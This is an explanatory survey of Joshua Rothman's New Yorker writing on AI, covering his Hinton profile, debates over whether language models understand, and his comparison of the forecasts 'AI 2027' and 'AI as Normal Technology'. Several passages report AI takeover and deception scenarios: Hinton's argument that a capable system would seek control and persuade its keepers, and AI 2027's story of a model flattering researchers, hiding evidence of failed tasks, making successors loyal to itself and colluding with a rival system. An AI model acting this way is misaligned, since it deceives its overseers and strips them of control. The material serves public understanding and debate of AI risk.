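# Joshua Rothman's New Yorker commentary on the future of AI, 2023–2025

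## Rothman's role and his 2023 profile of Geoffrey Hinton

Joshua Rothman is an American journalist and staff writer at *The New Yorker*, where he covers science, technology and philosophy. Between 2023 and 2025 he published several pieces about what current artificial intelligence (AI) systems can do, whether they think, and how they may affect work, reading and human control over events. He has no research background in AI and came to the subject from literature.

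Rothman studied for a doctorate in English, though he told Sophie Poole (2025), in *Joshua Rothman*, that his dissertation was really about philosophy of mind and looked at how novels express the fact that people are both brains and bodies. The 2008 financial crisis wiped out the market for professors as he was finishing. He went to *The Boston Globe* to write about ideas, then joined *The New Yorker* in 2012. An early biography, Carnegie Council's *Joshua D. Rothman*, lists him as archive editor. He later became ideas editor, commissioning and editing essays and writing a few of his own each year. By December 2024, when Poole interviewed him, he spoke of the editing job in the past tense and was writing a weekly column of roughly 2,000 words, "Open Questions". GoldLab Foundation's *Joshua Rothman*, a speaker's biography for a May 2026 event, describes the same job.

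The first of Rothman's main AI pieces is "Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built", a profile of about 10,000 words dated 13 November 2023. It ran in print as "Metamorphosis", in The New Yorker's special issue on AI. The later pieces include "Are We Taking A.I. Seriously Enough?" and "Why Even Try if You Have A.I.?" (both spring 2025), "Two Paths for A.I." (May 2025), "What's Happening to Reading?" (early summer 2025) and "In the Age of A.I., What Makes People Unique?". Truthdig's *Large Language Muddle*, a hostile essay about literary writers and chatbots, mockingly calls this genre the "AI-and-I essay", in which a sceptical author tries the technology and comes away shaken. This account draws on interviews with Rothman and Hinton and on other people's discussion of the essays, not on the essays themselves.

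### Why Hinton, and how Rothman prepared

Geoffrey Hinton is a British-Canadian computer scientist who spent decades working on neural networks. These are programs made of many simple units, loosely modelled on brain cells, that learn by changing the strengths of the connections between units. Most of his colleagues thought little of the approach for much of that time, but it now underlies systems like ChatGPT. Hinton received the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, according to Nobel Prize's *Geoffrey Hinton* (2024).

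Rothman explained why he profiled Hinton in an interview with the writing teacher Chip Scanlan for the journalism site Nieman Storyboard. He had been covering AI for a few years and thought the story was too sprawling for one article, since it goes back at least a century and involves philosophy, science fiction and business as well as engineering. He thought writing about Hinton would at least "get you into the ballpark". The magazine was also discussing an issue devoted to AI, and Hinton had recently begun to warn publicly about the technology.

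Rothman prepared for the profile by reading histories of AI and an oral history of neural networks. He also bought a textbook called *Deep Learning*, found that he couldn't follow the notation, and took an online course in linear algebra, which helped when Hinton started using equations in his explanations. He had already learned much of the philosophy of mind while working on his 2017 profile of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. This was useful because Hinton began their acquaintance by quizzing him on the subject. Rothman mentioned the quiz in a 2023 broadcast of *The New Yorker Radio Hour*, transcribed in WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton*. He also had a long conversation with ChatGPT about Hinton, AI and ethics, in which he tried out metaphors. He says he did this to experience using the system and didn't use it for the reporting or writing as such.

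Rothman spent four nights with Hinton at his cottage on an island in Ontario's Georgian Bay. He called other AI researchers only afterwards, because he wanted to meet Hinton as a person before meeting him as a technologist. About a dozen people spoke to him on background, but he quoted only a few, to keep the piece focused on Hinton.

Rothman told Scanlan that he "hoped to write a humanist piece", by which he partly meant one that anyone could read. The rest had to do with Hinton, whose second and third wives both died, and who told Rothman at the outset that any profile would have to include his wives. Rothman wove together Hinton's life and science from the first page. He wanted to show that one of the people most responsible for AI had no wish to escape or redefine being human, unlike the cold inventors in films such as *Ex Machina*.

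This approach makes the profile less useful as a guide to AI risk. Rothman told Poole that when he writes about a thinker, the implicit question is less whether the person is right than what type of person would hold those ideas. A profile written this way can make a frightening view understandable, even sympathetic, without testing it very hard.

Scanlan suggested that Hinton's warning about AI taking over was the story's central point. Rothman agreed that it was "a peg", a recent event that gives a magazine reason to run a story now. But he said the piece centred on whether artificial intelligence is a kind of real intelligence, which made the arrival of large language models, the text-predicting systems behind tools like ChatGPT, the more important peg. He opened the profile with a description of the brain so that readers would look inward and consider that the mind might be a kind of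 machine. He closed the first part with a dragonfly that Hinton had shown him. Its metamorphosis made Rothman think of a technology that people set going rather than assemble part by part, and whose final form they don't yet know.

### The autocomplete argument

If the profile's main question is whether the intelligence is real, a lot depends on an argument Hinton made repeatedly in 2023. He accepts that a large language model is autocomplete, a grander version of the phone feature that suggests the next word, but disputes the complaint that it is only that.

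During training, the model guesses the next word in a stretch of text. The training procedure then adjusts the network's connection strengths to make the correct word a little more likely, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Some words are easy to guess from the word or two before them, and a crude program can do this by counting which words tend to follow which. Other words are harder. For example, a model will do much better at continuing "The engineers closed the bridge because they had found a" if it has something that works like knowledge of bridges and why people close them. Further gains in accuracy therefore require more and more knowledge of what the text is about, and a network that ends up predicting extremely well must have acquired that knowledge. Hinton calls this understanding. In CBS News' *"Godfather of Artificial Intelligence" Geoffrey Hinton on the promise, risks*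 (2023), he said, "You have to be really intelligent to predict the next word really accurately."

Hinton compared this kind of understanding to intuition in PBS's *Geoffrey Hinton Warns of the “Existential Threat” of AI* (2023). It differs from the kind that earlier AI researchers tried to build with sentence-like symbols and rules for deriving new ones. If people had to make all cats one sex and all dogs the other, he expects they would find it more natural to make the cats female, even though this makes no biological sense. In his account, they don't reason their way to that answer. After years of absorbing associations, the brain's pattern of activity for "cat" resembles the pattern for "woman" more than the one for "man", and he says language models learn patterns of this sort too.

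Hinton offered his own tests as evidence. He had long checked whether a system could follow what was going on by seeing if it could explain why a joke was funny, and a Google chatbot called PaLM could. He also gave GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, a riddle about a house with white, blue and yellow rooms, where yellow paint fades to white within a year, and asked how to have every room white in two years. GPT-4 advised repainting the blue rooms and leaving the yellow ones alone, since painting them would waste resources. The answer is correct and takes a little planning, but this is a single riddle, and CBS News gave viewers no way to know whether the training text had contained something similar.

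Rothman objected in the radio interview that writing feels to him like a deliberate act directed from the top, unlike the learned reflexes of riding a bike. Hinton asked him to think about the middle of a sentence, when a word comes to mind and seems to fit. The writer has no idea where the word came from, Hinton said, though he can make up a story later. Hinton added that choosing the word draws on more or less everything the writer has ever learned, and told Rothman, "You're just an auto-complete device."

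When Scanlan later asked Rothman what he made of that, Rothman said he didn't take it as an insult to himself or to humanity. He thought it hard to dispute that something like autocomplete, an unconscious process that extrapolates from what has already happened, is a big part of mental life and "maybe even the bulk" of it. He also joked that he had extrapolated one piece of general knowledge in the profile from his training data.

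Rothman's claim is weaker than Hinton's, and I think easier to defend.

If much of human thought is prediction, calling a machine a predictor doesn't prove that it can't think. To show that it does think, Hinton still needs his premise that very good prediction requires understanding.

The strongest objection is to that premise. The linguist Emily Bender calls language models "stochastic parrots". As Truthdig summarizes her point, they recombine the text they have taken in by elaborate statistical guesswork, and readers mistake the result for thought. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's version, in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, is easier to test. If a model understands a problem, a harmless change to the wording shouldn't matter. Researchers at Apple added irrelevant details to simple arithmetic problems from a widely used benchmark. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday,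 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, five of them smaller than average. The answer is 190, because the kiwis' size doesn't affect the count. All the models they tested did substantially worse on these variations than on the originals, as one would expect if the models had partly learned what such problems usually look like.

Hinton replies that "just statistics" describes only the training procedure. He told CBS that designing such a procedure is a bit like designing the principle of evolution. The procedure produces a complicated network that nobody fully understands, so its simplicity doesn't settle what the network can do. This reply is less helpful against the kiwi problems. The best answer to those is that understanding comes in degrees, and a model that stumbles over a stray detail may still understand a good deal. That seems fair, but it reduces the argument to the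 claim that training for prediction creates a pressure towards understanding. Only tests on unfamiliar problems can show how far a given model has got, and the Apple result applies to the models of its day, not to later ones.

### Hinton's warning

Hinton left Google in May 2023 so that he could talk about AI without considering how it would affect the company. He had believed for about 50 years that making computer models more like brains would improve them. Now he suspected that the machines already learned better than brains do. He told PBS that the chatbots of the time had about a trillion connections, compared with the brain's 100 trillion, yet held thousands of times more common-sense knowledge than any person. Ten thousand copies of one network can also each train on different data and then pool what they learned by copying connection strengths. This transfers trillions of bits a second,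 while people share knowledge in sentences at hundreds of bits a second.

Hinton then turns to what he calls the existential threat, the chance that AI becomes more intelligent than people and takes control. When Rothman asked him on the radio why it would, Hinton answered that an effective system has to be able to set its own subgoals, as a traveller going home to the United States first has to get to an airport. Getting more control is a subgoal that helps with almost any goal, and he argued that a capable system would work this out without malice or an ego. Denying it direct access to the controls wouldn't help much, since a system much smarter than its keepers could persuade them to operate the controls for it. Sara Brown reported the same reasoning from a conference talk that May in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*.

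This difficulty is called the alignment problem, where alignment means making an AI system act as its developers or users intend. For Hinton, that requires giving a system goals that make it useful and also ensure that it never wants to take over. He told Rothman that nobody knew how to do that, and that a law against dangerous AI would not help while nobody knew how to build safe AI.

He had little to offer by way of a remedy. He declined to sign the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, because he thought the technology too useful for anyone to stop. He wanted spending on safety raised from about 1 percent of the total to something like half. He saw one encouraging sign in the fact that no government wants to lose control to a machine, which might make rivals cooperate as they did to avoid nuclear war. On the odds he refused to commit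 himself, and said that beyond about five years the future was fog. Even critics of his views on understanding shared some of the unease. When Hinton told CBS that humanity does not know what it's doing, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus tended to agree, in a response that Stephen Downes reproduces in downes.ca's *What was Gary Marcus thinking, in that interview with Geoff Hinton?*

Hinton's position had changed little by the time of a later interview with the podcaster Steven Bartlett, which The Singju Post transcribed. He attributed most of the risks, and all of the short-term ones, to people misusing AI. He still saw a real danger that AI gets very smart and decides it doesn't need people, and he still said that nobody knows how large that danger is.

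David Remnick, the magazine's editor and the host of the radio programme, introduced Hinton as an apostate. Rothman saw him as a realist who was trying neither to promote AI nor to condemn it. He told Remnick that Hinton's view "freaked me out personally", though he found it more consistent than that of people who call the technology unstoppable and then sign letters asking to stop it. Rothman had asked Hinton why people don't just unplug AI. Hinton thought the question was reasonable but that unplugging it was a hopeless prospect, given competition between nations.

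Remnick then asked whether the benefits outweigh the threat. Rothman said, "I think it's worth it." Before the profile he had thought of AI as "just statistics", but learning its history had left him far more impressed. He said that people are smart, and that if they can build AI they can hopefully control it in some way. Nothing Hinton had told him about alignment supports that hope, which Rothman presented as an overall feeling. He returned to the programme in April 2025 to discuss taking AI seriously, in WNYC Studios' *Why the Tech Giant Nvidia May Own the Future*.

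## What Rothman expected in 2025: a fast future and a slow one

Rothman returned to *The New Yorker Radio Hour* in April 2025, just after the magazine published his essay "Are We Taking A.I. Seriously Enough?". Truthdig's account of the essay says he gave ChatGPT a tedious personal-finance task and had both an "Aha!" and an "uh-oh" moment. He came away convinced that the technology had arrived. Remnick wanted to know how it would develop next.

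In the first part of the broadcast, which WNYC Studios transcribed, the journalist Stephen Witt described Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, as having no such worries. Witt said Huang thinks AI is the greatest thing since electricity, and that arguing against it is as pointless as arguing against electricity. Remnick then brought in Rothman, whom he took to be more optimistic than Hinton, and soon asked how he could be so calm. Rothman said he wasn't really calm and was "pretty freaked out about it."

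### The two scenarios

Rothman had two scenarios in mind. In one, people are living in a science fiction novel, where the technology is coming next year or the year after and they have little opportunity to intervene. Remnick asked whether he believed this because Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said so. Rothman's reason was that AI will learn to improve itself. In this process, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the same. If each generation speeds up work on the next, several years' progress could fit into months, and a legislature that takes a year to pass a bill would always be regulating an older system than the one in use.

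In the slow scenario, the technology "just takes a while", which gives people time to weigh in. Rothman thought it would not be a bad thing to agree on boundaries that AI must not cross, or to write them into law. His one concrete proposal was to extend existing laws that protect children online to stop computers from pretending to be adults and preying on children. He hoped that within a few years people would start thinking ahead about technology, which he said they had never done.

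Rothman gave no probability for either scenario and said there isn't one answer to how things will go. This is honest, but his view is hard to check. The fast scenario can be dated to 2026 or 2027, since he was speaking in 2025. The slow one has no date and would fit almost any outcome except the fast one. He also didn't say exactly what would arrive. It could be superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all intellectual tasks, or something much more modest.

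The scenarios also link fast progress to AI doing its own research, but either could happen without the other. Progress might still take a decade if AI did most of the research, because experiments need chips and electricity, and companies might move quickly with human researchers. The chance to intervene also depends on more than speed. Rothman said that in his dream world a functional government would step in, and then that "we don't have one really". If that's true, it is a problem for the slow scenario too, because extra time helps only if a government is willing and able to pass the law about computers and children.

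Rothman called the fast scenario the one that worries Hinton. Hinton's worry overlaps with that scenario but is broader, because his argument about control applies at any speed of development. Taking fifteen years to build a system doesn't make it safer unless people use those years to learn how to align it.

### The harms he named

When Remnick asked for Hinton's main concerns, Rothman gave several examples but didn't say which were Hinton's and which were his own.

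Rothman started with war. He reasoned that if AI makes countries much better at building technical things, the country with the best AI will have the best robot army. Remnick said that this was already visible in Ukraine. Rothman agreed, and added that the US government had a research programme on automated fighter planes. He then turned to government, where an AI might set the length of a criminal sentence or decide whether someone qualifies for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for Americans on low incomes. He argued that anyone who worries about incompetent government, whatever their politics, has reason to worry about automated government. In general, he said, people will lose some of their say in how things go to computers.

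The harms Rothman described could all happen in the slow future, without a machine that improves itself, and some had begun by the time he spoke. A state agency, for example, could hand benefit decisions to fairly ordinary software. People would then lose control because officials delegated one decision after another, without any machine trying to seize power. Rothman didn't list Hinton's takeover scenario, and he barely described the fast future. This focus on the slow future may be why he sounded calmer than he said he was.

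"Less of a say" is also a slightly odd way to describe sentencing, since defendants have never had much say in it. They would lose a person who has to answer for the decision. Rothman later took up this idea. Missouri S&T's *Joshua Rothman to speak on artificial intelligence April 22* (2026) announces a lecture called "What A.I. Can't Replace" and lists responsibility first among human roles, ahead of forming opinions and making art.

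### The smartphone argument

At several points in the interview, Rothman used the example of phones to argue for acting in spite of all this. In his account, society let phones replace old habits with new ones, and people came to regret it. He thought AI was similar enough for the same lesson to apply. An algorithm already decides which options people see on their phones, with a bias towards whatever is provocative or alarming, and he expected AI to take over more choices in much the same way. But he thought people know what to worry about this time, so they can set limits earlier.

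The history is roughly right. Remnick exaggerated when he said "We did nothing", as the laws on children's online safety that Rothman mentioned show. But in 2025, eighteen years after the first iPhone, Rothman's own school district was still debating whether to ban phones in schools. In *Staying Human*, Black Roberts (2025) similarly writes that people took up smartphones without loathing them and have only now reached a consensus that phones are probably a bad idea.

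At least one prominent writer, the linguist John McWhorter, disagrees with that consensus. His *Atlantic* essay "My Students Use AI. So What?" shrugs off concerns about phones, social media and AI shortcuts alike. Education Next's *Of AI and Our Desire to Believe the Kids are Alright* attacks the essay as a seductive kind of "tech surrender". Rothman's argument requires only enough regret about phones to produce rules, and a school district debating a ban probably has that much. But that regret is about children in classrooms, which is much narrower than regretting phones in general, so it supports a narrower lesson about AI.

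The claim that early knowledge leads to early limits is weaker. Black Roberts points out that generative AI drew intense objections as soon as it appeared. People said that students would cheat with it, that others would make deepfake pornography, and that it would replace human connection and destroy jobs. So AI came with the early warning that phones had lacked. Yet she also reports that the share of British undergraduates using ChatGPT or a similar tool for marked work rose from 53 to 88 percent in a year.

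If people can adopt a technology this quickly while objecting to it, ignorance can't be the whole reason they failed to set limits on phones. A student who dislikes AI still has to compete with classmates who use it, much as a teenager without a phone misses the group chat. Awareness alone doesn't solve this problem, but a rule can, because it binds everyone at once.

The comparison between phones and AI holds up fairly well in the slow scenario and badly in the fast one. A school that decides phones were a mistake can simply start collecting them. Phones don't become harder to collect over time, so the school still had that option after eighteen years of delay. If AI arrives within two years, a society would have to react nine times as fast as Rothman's school district did just to be debating a ban by then. And if Hinton is right about control, it may be impossible to reverse the mistake.

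The robot army fits the comparison poorly, however fast AI develops. One school district can ban phones regardless of what other districts do, but a country that gives up automated weapons has to worry about rivals that keep them. Sentencing and Medicaid are easier, since a single state can decide to keep human judges and caseworkers. But the people affected never took up the technology themselves, so they can't protect themselves by changing their habits.

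One can defend Rothman's advice without knowing which future is coming by assuming that nothing anyone does will affect the fast scenario. Effort would then make a difference only in the slow one, so people should act as if they were in it, even if they think it unlikely. Rothman didn't make this argument explicitly, but it fits what he said. The assumption may be wrong, however. Alignment research, or a legal power to halt a dangerous training run, might matter most in the fast scenario, but only if someone had prepared it beforehand. Anyone who thought that scenario likely would give those things much higher priority than a rule about screens in classrooms.

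### Who should set the limits

Remnick asked whether this leaves the job of moral philosopher to people like Huang. Rothman thought it already had in practice, and he partly blamed himself. He said that, as a humanist who works in media, he needed to think harder about what AI should and shouldn't do in his own world, and to talk about it.

His main example was school. He said many people who work in AI regard schools as a century-old institution that could just go away, perhaps with better learning as a result. He found this a very narrow view of what schools do and how children live. He didn't want screens to replace teachers, and he thought teachers and parents now needed to say so. It makes sense for them to speak up. An engineer may be able to show that a tutoring program raises test scores, but knowing how to build the program doesn't make anyone an authority on what else children get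 from spending the day with a teacher and thirty classmates.

Rothman admitted that it sounds ridiculous to tell people to make their voices heard against a technological juggernaut, but he argued that they hadn't tried. Remnick said they hadn't tried because they feel powerless. The technology is complex, he said, and they have no political means of influencing it. Rothman agreed that people feel this way but denied that they are totally powerless, and cited the debate over phones in his school district. He found it absurd that the debate had started only in 2025, but since it had, he saw no reason not to discuss AI as well. He compared phones to a hot stove that people had already touched, and AI to a furnace they might decide not to walk into.

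This answers Remnick's objection about complexity, because people can want phones out of classrooms without understanding how a phone's processor works. It is a weaker answer to his objection about political power, because parents who can influence a school board still can't influence what Nvidia or OpenAI builds.

The Truthdig essay criticising Rothman, an editorial first published in the literary magazine *n+1*, gives a better example in the Hollywood writers' strike of 2023. The Writers Guild of America won a contract that bars studios from replacing writers with AI or requiring them to use it. The writers didn't need influence over AI developers, because they could put pressure on the employers who would have bought the technology. They also had a strong union, and the editorial concedes that the media and universities will probably never be as unionised as film. For those fields it suggests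 in-class exams, refusing to publish AI-written text, and stigma.

The same editorial accuses Rothman and similar essayists of ending in "cowed resignation", which is a poor description of the interview, where he kept returning to the need for limits. The editorial's advice, that people should stop acting as if "impotence in some realms means impotence everywhere", is close to what he told Remnick. They differ more about the technology. Rothman wanted limits because he thought AI was powerful, while the editorial calls it a weak and crude machine and predicted that its rapid improvement would stall, which hasn't happened.

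The title "Why Even Try If You Have A.I.?" might fit the accusation better, but it is weak evidence that Rothman had given up, because the titles in his column are usually questions for him to work through. He told Poole about an earlier one, "Should You Just Give Up?", which asks when efforts become futile and what the point of futile efforts is. He considered that a genuine, old question. The editorial mentions "Why Even Try If You Have A.I.?" for its dismay and doesn't discuss its argument.

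His other public conversations about AI are about much the same question he set himself on the radio, which was what the technology should and shouldn't do in his own world. WashU's *What does time well spent look like in a world of AI?* advertises a discussion with Ian Bogost, who helps run the university's public scholarship programme, about how AI changes the use of time and which human practices are worth preserving. In *The New Yorker’s Josh Rothman on AI reconstructing culture*, the podcaster Corrine interviewed him about his essay "A.I. Is Coming for Culture". One topic of the episode is whether a fandom like Taylor Swift's could form around music made by AI, and whether that would necessarily be bad.

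## The two forecasts compared in "Two Paths for A.I."

In May 2025, a month after the broadcast, Rothman published "Two Paths for A.I.", which compares two more detailed versions of the fast and slow futures. "AI 2027" describes a scenario in which automated research leads to superintelligence within three years. The essay "AI as Normal Technology" forecasts that AI will change society over decades and under human control.

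Rothman compared the two forecasts early, and the comparison soon became common. Ethan Zuckerman made it in Prospect that June, and Programmable Mutter's *Understanding AI as a social technology* describes how the columnist Ezra Klein used the two forecasts to represent "two different visions of how these next years will unfold."

The forecasters have said little about Rothman's comparison. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote the slow forecast, listed his article among press coverage in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, in September 2025, with one sentence noting that he contrasted the two works. The team behind the fast forecast remarked that circumstances had cast them as "foils" to the other team, but didn't mention Rothman.

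### How AI 2027 gets to superintelligence

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* on 3 April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote it with Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean. They worked forward one period at a time, drawing on about 25 tabletop exercises and feedback from more than 100 people. *AI 2027* tells the story of OpenBrain, a fictional American company racing its American rivals and a Chinese company called DeepCent.

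OpenBrain focuses on AI that speeds up AI research. In late 2025 it trains Agent-1, which is good at many things and especially at helping with this research. By early 2026 the company makes algorithmic progress 50 percent faster than it would without AI. With this "progress multiplier" of 1.5, a week of work, including the time spent running experiments, yields what would otherwise take a week and a half.

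The multiplier applies only to progress from better algorithms, which the authors think account for about half of AI progress. The rest comes from more computing power. If the two halves add up, a multiplier of 1.5 makes overall progress 25 percent faster, and Agent-2, which triples the pace of algorithmic work in January 2027, would double the overall pace.

Producing superintelligence by the end of the year would require recursive self-improvement to keep raising the multiplier, because doubling wouldn't be enough. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) summarizes how this happens. In March 2027 OpenBrain's AI becomes better than the best human programmers at coding AI systems. By summer the company has hundreds of thousands of AI researchers that are smarter than any person. With 300,000 of them working at 60 times human speed, the AI starts designing its own successor.

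Kokotajlo and his co-authors don't think such acceleration can continue indefinitely. Suppose the computing power needed to train a model like GPT-4 has been halving every year, and progress suddenly becomes 100 times faster. The requirement would then halve every 3.65 days. But if human researchers would have run out of improvements after five to ten years, AI researchers would run out after 18 to 37 days. The scenario therefore depends on how much improvement remains and how fast AI can find it.

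The danger comes from handing AI systems research that people can't check. OpenBrain trains a model on written goals and rules it wants the model to follow, but nobody can read the finished network well enough to know whether the training worked, so researchers have to judge by its behaviour. Agent-1 tends to flatter them, and in a few rigged demonstrations it hides evidence that it failed at a task. People can catch some of this while they still do the research. Once the AI designs the next model, it can make that model loyal to itself instead of to people, and competition gives OpenBrain a reason not to pause and investigate.

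The story then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, the United States and China each rely on misaligned systems for defense against the other, and the systems make a deal with each other. In the "slowdown" ending, people keep enough control to survive. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a later reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, attributes part of that survival to a mediocre control system that buys time. The story's authors wrote the race ending first and added the other to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises, so the presence of two endings does not imply that they are equally likely.

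The dates in *AI 2027* are less certain than its title suggests. In a note added in November 2025, the authors explained that 2027 had been their most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do whatever people can do, but that their median estimates were somewhat later. The medians were later because the many years after 2027 had a higher combined probability, even though none of them was as likely as 2027 itself. Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario's timeline was similar to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. By publication that median was 2028, and Lifland's and Larsen's were both 2031. By November 2025 Kokotajlo had moved to 2030, Larsen to 2033 and Lifland to 2035.

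Those are large revisions for seven months, but they don't change the mechanism. The authors also allowed that the main transition, from AI that can mostly do a research engineer's job to AI that beats everyone at everything, could go up to five times faster or slower than the one year they forecast. At the slow end, governments would have about five years to respond, which is closer to Rothman's slow future than to his fast one.

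### Why Narayanan and Kapoor expect decades

In the Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too. They expect AI to matter a great deal, but they deny that its effects will arrive all at once or that people need a technical breakthrough to stay in control of it.

*Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* questions the name "normal technology". It cites an interview in which Narayanan seems to imagine chief executives handing most of their big decisions to AI, and says it is hard to call such a system normal. Narayanan and Kapoor have since said that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world.

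They distinguish three stages that forecasters often treat as one. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. Diffusion is the spread of the products through the economy, as people and organizations change how they work. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a slide presentation of the argument, Narayanan gives the example of language models leading to an AI code editor, which individuals then use to make simple apps.

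Invention can stall when researchers crowd around popular ideas. The field sidelined neural networks for decades, and Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that it may now be stuck on the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Limits on computing power also slow invention. But they rely little on these delays, since they think their argument would hold even if methods improved arbitrarily fast.

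Products take longer because a good method still has to work reliably where mistakes have serious consequences. The program AlphaZero played chess against itself and within a few hours could beat any human. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software allows more driving and more driving yields better data. This took over two decades because developers couldn't safely put many unproven cars on the road. A lot of knowledge inside organizations is also unwritten, so a system can't learn it from text. For this reason Narayanan and Kapoor distrust exam scores as a guide to usefulness. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10 percent on the bar exam, which tests knowledge of the law more than the judgment needed for a legal filing.

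Diffusion is slow partly for safety reasons. A tool for predicting sepsis from the company Epic looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly predicting what the doctor already knew. Less dangerous changes take time as well. Electricity barely raised measured productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first generating station, until factory owners redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained people. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but its use accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

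Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to spend the time this gives them on resilience, meaning a society's capacity to absorb harm and keep functioning. Their suggestions include early-warning systems, incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and help for defenders, such as software developers, in adopting AI. They oppose nonproliferation, or policies that limit who can have powerful AI, such as licences to build it or bans on models that anyone can download. They argue that the knowledge needed to build such AI is already widespread, so enforcement would have to become harsher as training became cheaper. Nonproliferation would also leave many products dependent on a few companies' models, so a flaw in one model could affect every product that relies on it.

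Narayanan and Kapoor concede that whether to promote freely available models depends on which forecast is right. Such models help defenders and spread power if AI is a normal technology, but they could make a superintelligence harder to control. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend promoting them cautiously and being ready to change course. Being ready to change course is a weak safeguard, since nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

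Slow diffusion also does nothing to stop criminals, who can use AI without first reorganizing a company. Kapoor and Narayanan make this point in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight Institute in May 2026. They were answering the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepts their view of the labour market but thinks the risks justify restrictions on what companies can release. They call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts on anticipated harm, burdens people not directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. They think such restrictions would give at most a few months' protection before similar models became widely available, and that the urgent task is to secure places like hospitals, schools and power grids. But they admit that the federal government has done little of this, so their preferred alternative is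 also largely untried.

### Would automated research make the limits irrelevant?

Both teams expect AI to do a growing share of AI research. They disagree about what would happen if it did all of it.

AI Futures Project argues that ordinary barriers to adoption hardly apply inside AI labs, which are lightly regulated, skilled with the technology and quick to use their own newest models. The research loop could be completed there while hospitals and factories carried on as before. The resulting superintelligence could then help remove obstacles elsewhere, for instance by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. The scenario requires rapid adoption only by the labs, the government and the military, so statistics about the average office worker are weak evidence against it. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis.

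Alexander was surprised that they had also barely discussed recursive self-improvement. They replied in the AI as Normal Technology newsletter that the main bottlenecks to building and using powerful AI are outside the system, and that a better technical design can't remove them. Even if an AI has redesigned itself, a new drug still has to be tested on patients and approved by a regulator. In a footnote, they acknowledged that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

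The forecast in AI 2027 holds only if the research loop can run inside a lab and the AI it produces can then overcome the limits outside. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt both. They think AI as adaptable as the best people would need feedback from the real world, which would limit how fast anyone could build it. The AI 2027 team treats this as a matter of how efficiently a system learns from data. They argue that the two decades spent on self-driving cars can't reflect a fixed limit on learning speed, because teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice. This is fair for driving, although a teenager starts with some sixteen years' experience of moving around. It is less persuasive for drugs or economic policy, where even a very efficient learner has to wait for trial results.

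Nobody has observed how a superintelligence would handle bureaucracy, so the two teams argue about outside limits using evidence of how people adopt AI now. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, and argues that the most aggressive adopters set the pace. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but their uses included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12 percent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent the year before. The teams are unlikely to agree on how doctors would use a future system when they disagree about how doctors use AI today.

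More data of this kind may not help much. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, the adoption figures are ambiguous. Fast uptake suggests that barriers are lower than they were for earlier technologies. The lack of a clear effect on the whole economy is consistent with slow integration, but also with the early years of a technology whose benefits arrive late, as electricity's did.

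The two sides also disagree about safety. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can keep AI in check by auditing it, monitoring it and restricting its access, without solving alignment first. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that its true probability might be zero and that further research could resolve the uncertainty. The AI 2027 team agrees that such controls help while AI is near human level, but argues that relying on them against a superintelligence would be like relying on a secure web connection against Mossad. The team also compares the category of speculative risk to the reasoning of people who, in early 2020, thought a COVID pandemic required too many unproven assumptions to worry about.

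The COVID comparison is a good reason not to treat an uncertain risk as zero, but it doesn't show how large the risk from A.I. is. Narayanan and Kapoor do support more research to find out.

### Is there a middle ground?

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in the AI as Normal Technology newsletter in September 2025 that a middle position is "surprisingly hard" to construct. They think the two works rest on different accounts of how technology affects society, so combining ideas from both is likely to produce a contradiction. For the same reason, they expect that if they are wrong, they will be completely wrong. When the AI 2027 team asks them what 2035 or 2045 will look like, they decline to write a scenario because they think very different futures remain possible, depending on what people and institutions choose. They also suggest that their view is already the moderate one, and that only people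 in Silicon Valley would call it sceptical.

They weaken the point themselves by adding that their economic and safety arguments barely overlap, and that a reader can consistently accept one set and reject the other, as Thompson later did. Someone could also expect the research loop to run inside the labs but hospitals to change slowly.

In July, some members of the teams attended a workshop where participants spent two days looking for strongly held disagreements about the near term and, to their surprise, found none. Nicholas Carlini then brought Kapoor and Narayanan together with Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen to write Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which lists eleven points of agreement.

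Several of these depend on what both teams call "strong AGI", meaning systems that learn, adapt, work independently and coordinate at least as well as top humans. They expect AI to behave like a normal technology until strong AGI exists, because automating one part of a process leaves another as the bottleneck. They think strong AGI probably won't arrive before 2029, though the AI 2027 team agrees "only barely". They also think AI could match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 but still be unable to reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029.

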